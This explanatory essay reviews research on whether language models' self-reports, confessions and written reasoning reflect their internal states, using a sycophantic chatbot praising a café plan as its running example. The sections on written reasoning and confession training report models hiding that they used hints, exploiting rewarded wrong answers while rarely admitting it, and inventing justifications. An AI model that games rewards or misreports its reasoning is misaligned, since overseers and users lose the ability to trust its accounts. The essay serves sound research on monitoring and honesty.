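After the chatbot praises the plan, the café owner might ask, "What do you really think?" The model predicts its reply from the transcript, which now contains the praise and a question implying that the praise was insincere. An admission of doubt would therefore fit the transcript whether or not the model had any doubts.

A model's report of an earlier judgement is evidence of that judgement only if the judgement helped to cause the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a model's report about itself introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that infers its opinion by rereading its own replies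 does not qualify. Finally, the model must register that it is in the state before reporting it. A model may fail this last condition if researchers stimulate it so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" out of habit and finish with "love" because of the stimulation, without having recognised anything about itself.

A model's report of its own judgement can be accurate without being based on that judgement. If a chatbot tells every café owner that it secretly doubted their plan, it will be right about the plans it did doubt. But it would have said the same about a plan it rated highly, so the report gives no information about what it judged.

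### Predicting their own answers

One simple self-report is a model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models for this probability before they answered factual questions. Such estimates are well calibrated if, for example, the model is right on about 70% of the questions to which it gives 70%. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) summarises this and later work as some evidence that calibration carries over to new kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether models predicted their own knowledge better than other models did, with mixed but generally positive results. As with probes for correctness, part of the success could come from recognising hard questions.

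Binder and colleagues asked models to predict their own behaviour. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", it should answer "u" when asked in a separate conversation what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on questions like this about itself, and trained GPT-4o on the same questions about Llama. On new tasks, Llama correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, correctly predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was correct about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was correct about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time.

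The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of another model's answers. None of the training questions asked about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests that the predictions depended on the model's current state, not just on memorised facts about itself. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates its answer internally ("Fuji") and then reads off the property, such as the second letter ("u").

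That ability would not help the café owner much. Without the special training, the models did little or no better than always guessing the most common answer. Even with it, they could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They were also no better than another model at predicting their own sycophancy. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change an answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o's predictions about Llama.

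Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so one could predict itself better simply because it resembles itself more. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which training began. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was

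log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sentence. The other measure came from asking the model which sentence was better. If models can introspect, a model's stated preferences should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a near-twin.

One model's statements matched another's probabilities more closely when the two models were more similar, but being the same model added no further benefit. The statements and the probabilities both usually identified the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly with each other. A model may therefore use partly different knowledge when it writes a sentence and when it answers a question about that sentence. If the same is true of business plans, asking the chatbot for its real opinion might trigger a different computation from the one that produced its praise.

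### Injected thoughts

To test whether a model can report a particular hidden state, researchers need to know what the state is. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, solved this problem in 2025 by putting a known state into the model. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the method to neurosurgery.

Lindsey first recorded Claude's hidden state after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. The resulting list of numbers represents bread. He then told Claude that researchers might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials, he added the numbers for a concept to Claude's hidden states while it read the question and replied. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injected thought before mentioning the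 concept, and named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. But false alarms were common in some unreleased versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, and in models that had received only pre-training. Post-training therefore affects how readily a model claims to notice something in itself.

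Suppose a model detects a fifth of injections and never gives a false alarm, and that half of all trials contain an injection. If the model says yes, there was certainly an injection, but if it says no, the chance of one falls only from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or 44%. The researchers would learn almost nothing from a denial. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", Claude denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

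Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question "Did you think so all along?" He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into one of Claude's replies. In the next turn, Claude called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states from before the edited reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. Its account of the reply therefore depended on its earlier hidden states, as a sincere confession would have to. The account was still wrong, since Lindsey had written the word.

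Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. Neither gave a false alarm in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). These are the results among replies that made sense:

| Model | Detected an injection, best layer | Named the concept, best layer | Wrong guesses that were "apple" |
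|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |

The models often detected something unusual without identifying it, and guessed a common, concrete word. Even the correct guesses may not reflect recognition, because adding the numbers for "bread" also makes a model more likely to write "bread". Qwen identified far fewer concepts when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before it replied. A chatbot could likewise detect that something was wrong with its praise of a business plan, then guess a common complaint, such as high costs.

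Some of the detections may also come from a general tendency to say yes. At one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real at that setting, because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

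In some trials where the models denied an injection, their middle layers favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without an injection, and later layers then reduced the difference. The models seem to have computed a report and then suppressed it. The LessWrong essay *Introspection or entropy?* argues that current open models do not introspect, and raises the possibility that injection simply shifts answers towards "yes", even on unrelated questions. In Lederman and Mahowald's check, however, injection lowered the preference for "yes" on ordinary questions, so such a shift doesn't seem to explain their result.

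*Latent Introspection* (2026) gives some evidence that models can also report which concept was injected. The researchers injected a concept during the first turn only, so the transcript was the same with or without the injection. Under some prompts, the model's later answers contained information about which concept had been injected. But injection also shifted answers to deliberately confusing control questions by up to 25.8 percentage points.

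Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that in Lindsey's design "my state is unusual" and "someone altered my state" are true in the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models frequently classified these as injections, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. The models seem to have been detecting an anomaly, whatever its source.

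In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of these experiments, repeated several on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy". He concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models, though the models most likely to introspect belong to the leading companies and outsiders cannot inspect them. Even a clear positive result would only partly apply to the café, because an injected thought comes from outside the model's normal processing, whereas a low opinion of a weak plan would come from reading the plan and leave nothing unusual to notice.

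### Reports that need no access to hidden states

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment that resembles sycophancy more closely. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models false evidence against facts they knew, such as text naming Rome as the capital of France. They used the models' hidden states to measure how strongly each belief, Paris or Rome, was represented, and sorted the results into three groups. The models then learned from examples to predict which group a result belonged to, and this looked like introspection about competing beliefs.

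Singh and colleagues trained a classifier whose only input was the names involved, such as "Paris" and "Rome", as the model represents them before its first layer. It was right about the strength of the true belief in Gemma 3 27B 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma itself. For Llama 3 70B, the classifier and the model did about equally well. The classifier may have had an advantage, because it could learn from up to 450 examples and the models had only 30. So the result shows that the models could have succeeded without access to their beliefs, but it doesn't prove that they lacked access.

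The same objection applies when a second model describes the first model's hidden states in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, the better method answered 64% of questions correctly, and so did a model that saw only the original text. With Ministral, the text-only model did better, at 68% compared with 61%. When the describing model had learned facts that the other model had not, it often included those facts in its answers.

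Li and colleagues did not test the descriptions used by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who found unspoken suspicions of being tested and checked their main cases with independent methods. Those descriptions come from a different kind of training, but the café example would still need independent checks. If a description of the hidden states behind the praise mentioned an unaffordable rent, the describing model might have recovered the plan's figures from those states and judged the rent unaffordable itself.

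### Written reasoning as a self-report

Users may take a model's written reasoning as a record of what it really thought. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a hint affected the model's answer, an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including one that described the answer as the product of unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

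The reasoning that omitted the hints was longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to be brief. Training Claude to rely more on its reasoning for difficult mathematics and programming problems made it admit using the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers if they matched the hint. The models learned to exploit this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they admitted it in less than 2% of cases. They often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right.

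A model that doesn't mention a hint may not be concealing it, because the hint may have changed the answer without the model representing that influence in any form it could report. People can also be wrong about why they acted, and Singh and colleagues cite research going back to Nisbett and Wilson in 1977 in which people confidently gave false explanations of their own behaviour. Anthropic adds that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without reasoning, and that it may be harder for a model to leave out its real reasons on tasks that require reasoning.

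Newer results depend heavily on what researchers count as an admission. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched for keywords and found that Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints 99.3% of the time in its reasoning but only 79.9% of the time in its answer. DeepSeek R1 did so 95.5% of the time in its reasoning and 72.5% in its answer. R1's 95.5% is far above the 39% that Anthropic reported, but a keyword search may also count reasoning that mentions a hint without admitting its influence. The gap between reasoning and answer is more informative, because users who see only the answer miss some of what the model wrote about the hints.

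*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also compared models' written reasoning with the results of probes. At each point in the reasoning, probes on DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B predicted the final answer, while another model read the text and judged whether the reasoning had reached an answer yet. On exam questions that mostly required recall, the probes predicted the answer from near the beginning, long before it was clear from the text, and the models kept writing as though they were still deciding. On harder science questions, the probes started near chance, and for R1 they improved at almost the same rate as the model reading the text. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is partly a performance on easy questions and largely genuine on hard ones.

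Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Therefore I am. I Think*, when models decided whether to use a software tool. A probe could sometimes decode the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the hidden states reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model's reasoning then often justified the new decision. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), probes predicted a model's decision no better than the text alone until at least three quarters of the way through its reasoning. Their AUC rose to 0.976 at the end. A probe's output at that point could match the model's stated reason perfectly even if the model did not have that reason when it began reasoning.

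A probe that seems to detect a model's decision can also be detecting only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied puzzles in which a model discusses several candidates before choosing one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A separate probe at the same point identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. With another model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate, so the finding does not refute every claim of an early decision. If a probe found "weak" in the café chatbot's reasoning, though, researchers would have to check that the model wasn't just about to mention the plan's weak points.

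### Training models to confess

If models don't volunteer what they have done, developers can try rewarding them for disclosing it. In December 2025, OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 to answer a request and then write a separate confession about whether it had followed its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty and scored the answer separately, so the model could admit to a shortcut without losing any reward for its answer. OpenAI reported that the model often confessed when its answer had been misleading, and that training made its confessions modestly more honest.

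This works best when a grader can check the confession. If a model claims to have run a test that it skipped, the record of its actions shows that it didn't run the test. But nobody can check whether a chatbot privately thought a café would fail. A grader would have to guess, and if it tended to rate admissions of doubt as more honest than denials, training would teach the chatbot to claim doubts it never had. The false alarms in some of Lindsey's models show that reports of this kind can become too frequent.

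Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, such as how much price should matter. The models could then report those weights accurately. But they may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing the choice as they made it. Singh and colleagues also point out that training on a task may give a model a mechanism specific to that task, which would not show a general ability to introspect.

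*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes comparing a model's reports with three controls: trials in which nothing changes, trials with a random disturbance of similar impact, and the guesses of an observer who sees only the visible text. Researchers could apply the same idea to the invented town where north-facing cafés fail. After the model had praised several plans, they would ask what it really thought. Its answers would be informative if it confessed doubts about the north-facing cafés but not the south-facing ones, and if an observer who read the conversation without knowing the rule could not predict which plans it doubted.

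### What a confession tells the café owner

How much the owner should learn from a confession depends on how often the chatbot would confess if it had no hidden opinion. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 30% chance that it privately rated the plan as weak. Suppose also that it would confess 90% of the time if it had, and 80% of the time if it had not, because the question invites a confession. After a confession, the probability is

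(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.33,

so the owner has learned almost nothing. If the chatbot would confess only 10% of the time without a hidden opinion, the probability would rise to 0.79. Nobody has measured these rates for business plans, but the injection experiments and the changeable verdicts on research proposals give little reason to assume the second case. A denial is weak evidence too, since models miss most injected thoughts.

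The owner can learn more by observing what the chatbot does than by asking it about itself. Binder and colleagues similarly note of their own experiments that anyone who wants to know how a model would respond to a situation can put it in that situation. The owner could open a new conversation, with memory of earlier chats switched off, and present the plan without saying who wrote it, instead of asking "Would you have said this to a stranger?"

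The owner could also have the chatbot compare the café plan with a rival plan of similar length, in several new conversations and in both orders. If the chatbot keeps choosing the rival, it has a fairly stable preference against the café plan. That wouldn't show that the preference was active when the chatbot originally praised the plan, but the owner would learn more about the plan from these comparisons than from a confession.

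The chatbot's reasons matter more than its tone. The owner can't check a statement like "I was being too nice", but can compare a rent of 40% of takings with what surviving cafés pay. That comparison is equally useful whether the chatbot identified the problem at the start or only when pressed. The owner can also test whether the verdict depends on the stated reason, much as Anthropic did with hints. This involves lowering the rent to 15% in a copy of the plan and asking again in a new conversation. If the chatbot now predicts that the café will survive, the rent probably did affect its verdict. If it predicts failure just as confidently but cites the menu instead, the rent was probably not the main reason for its first prediction.
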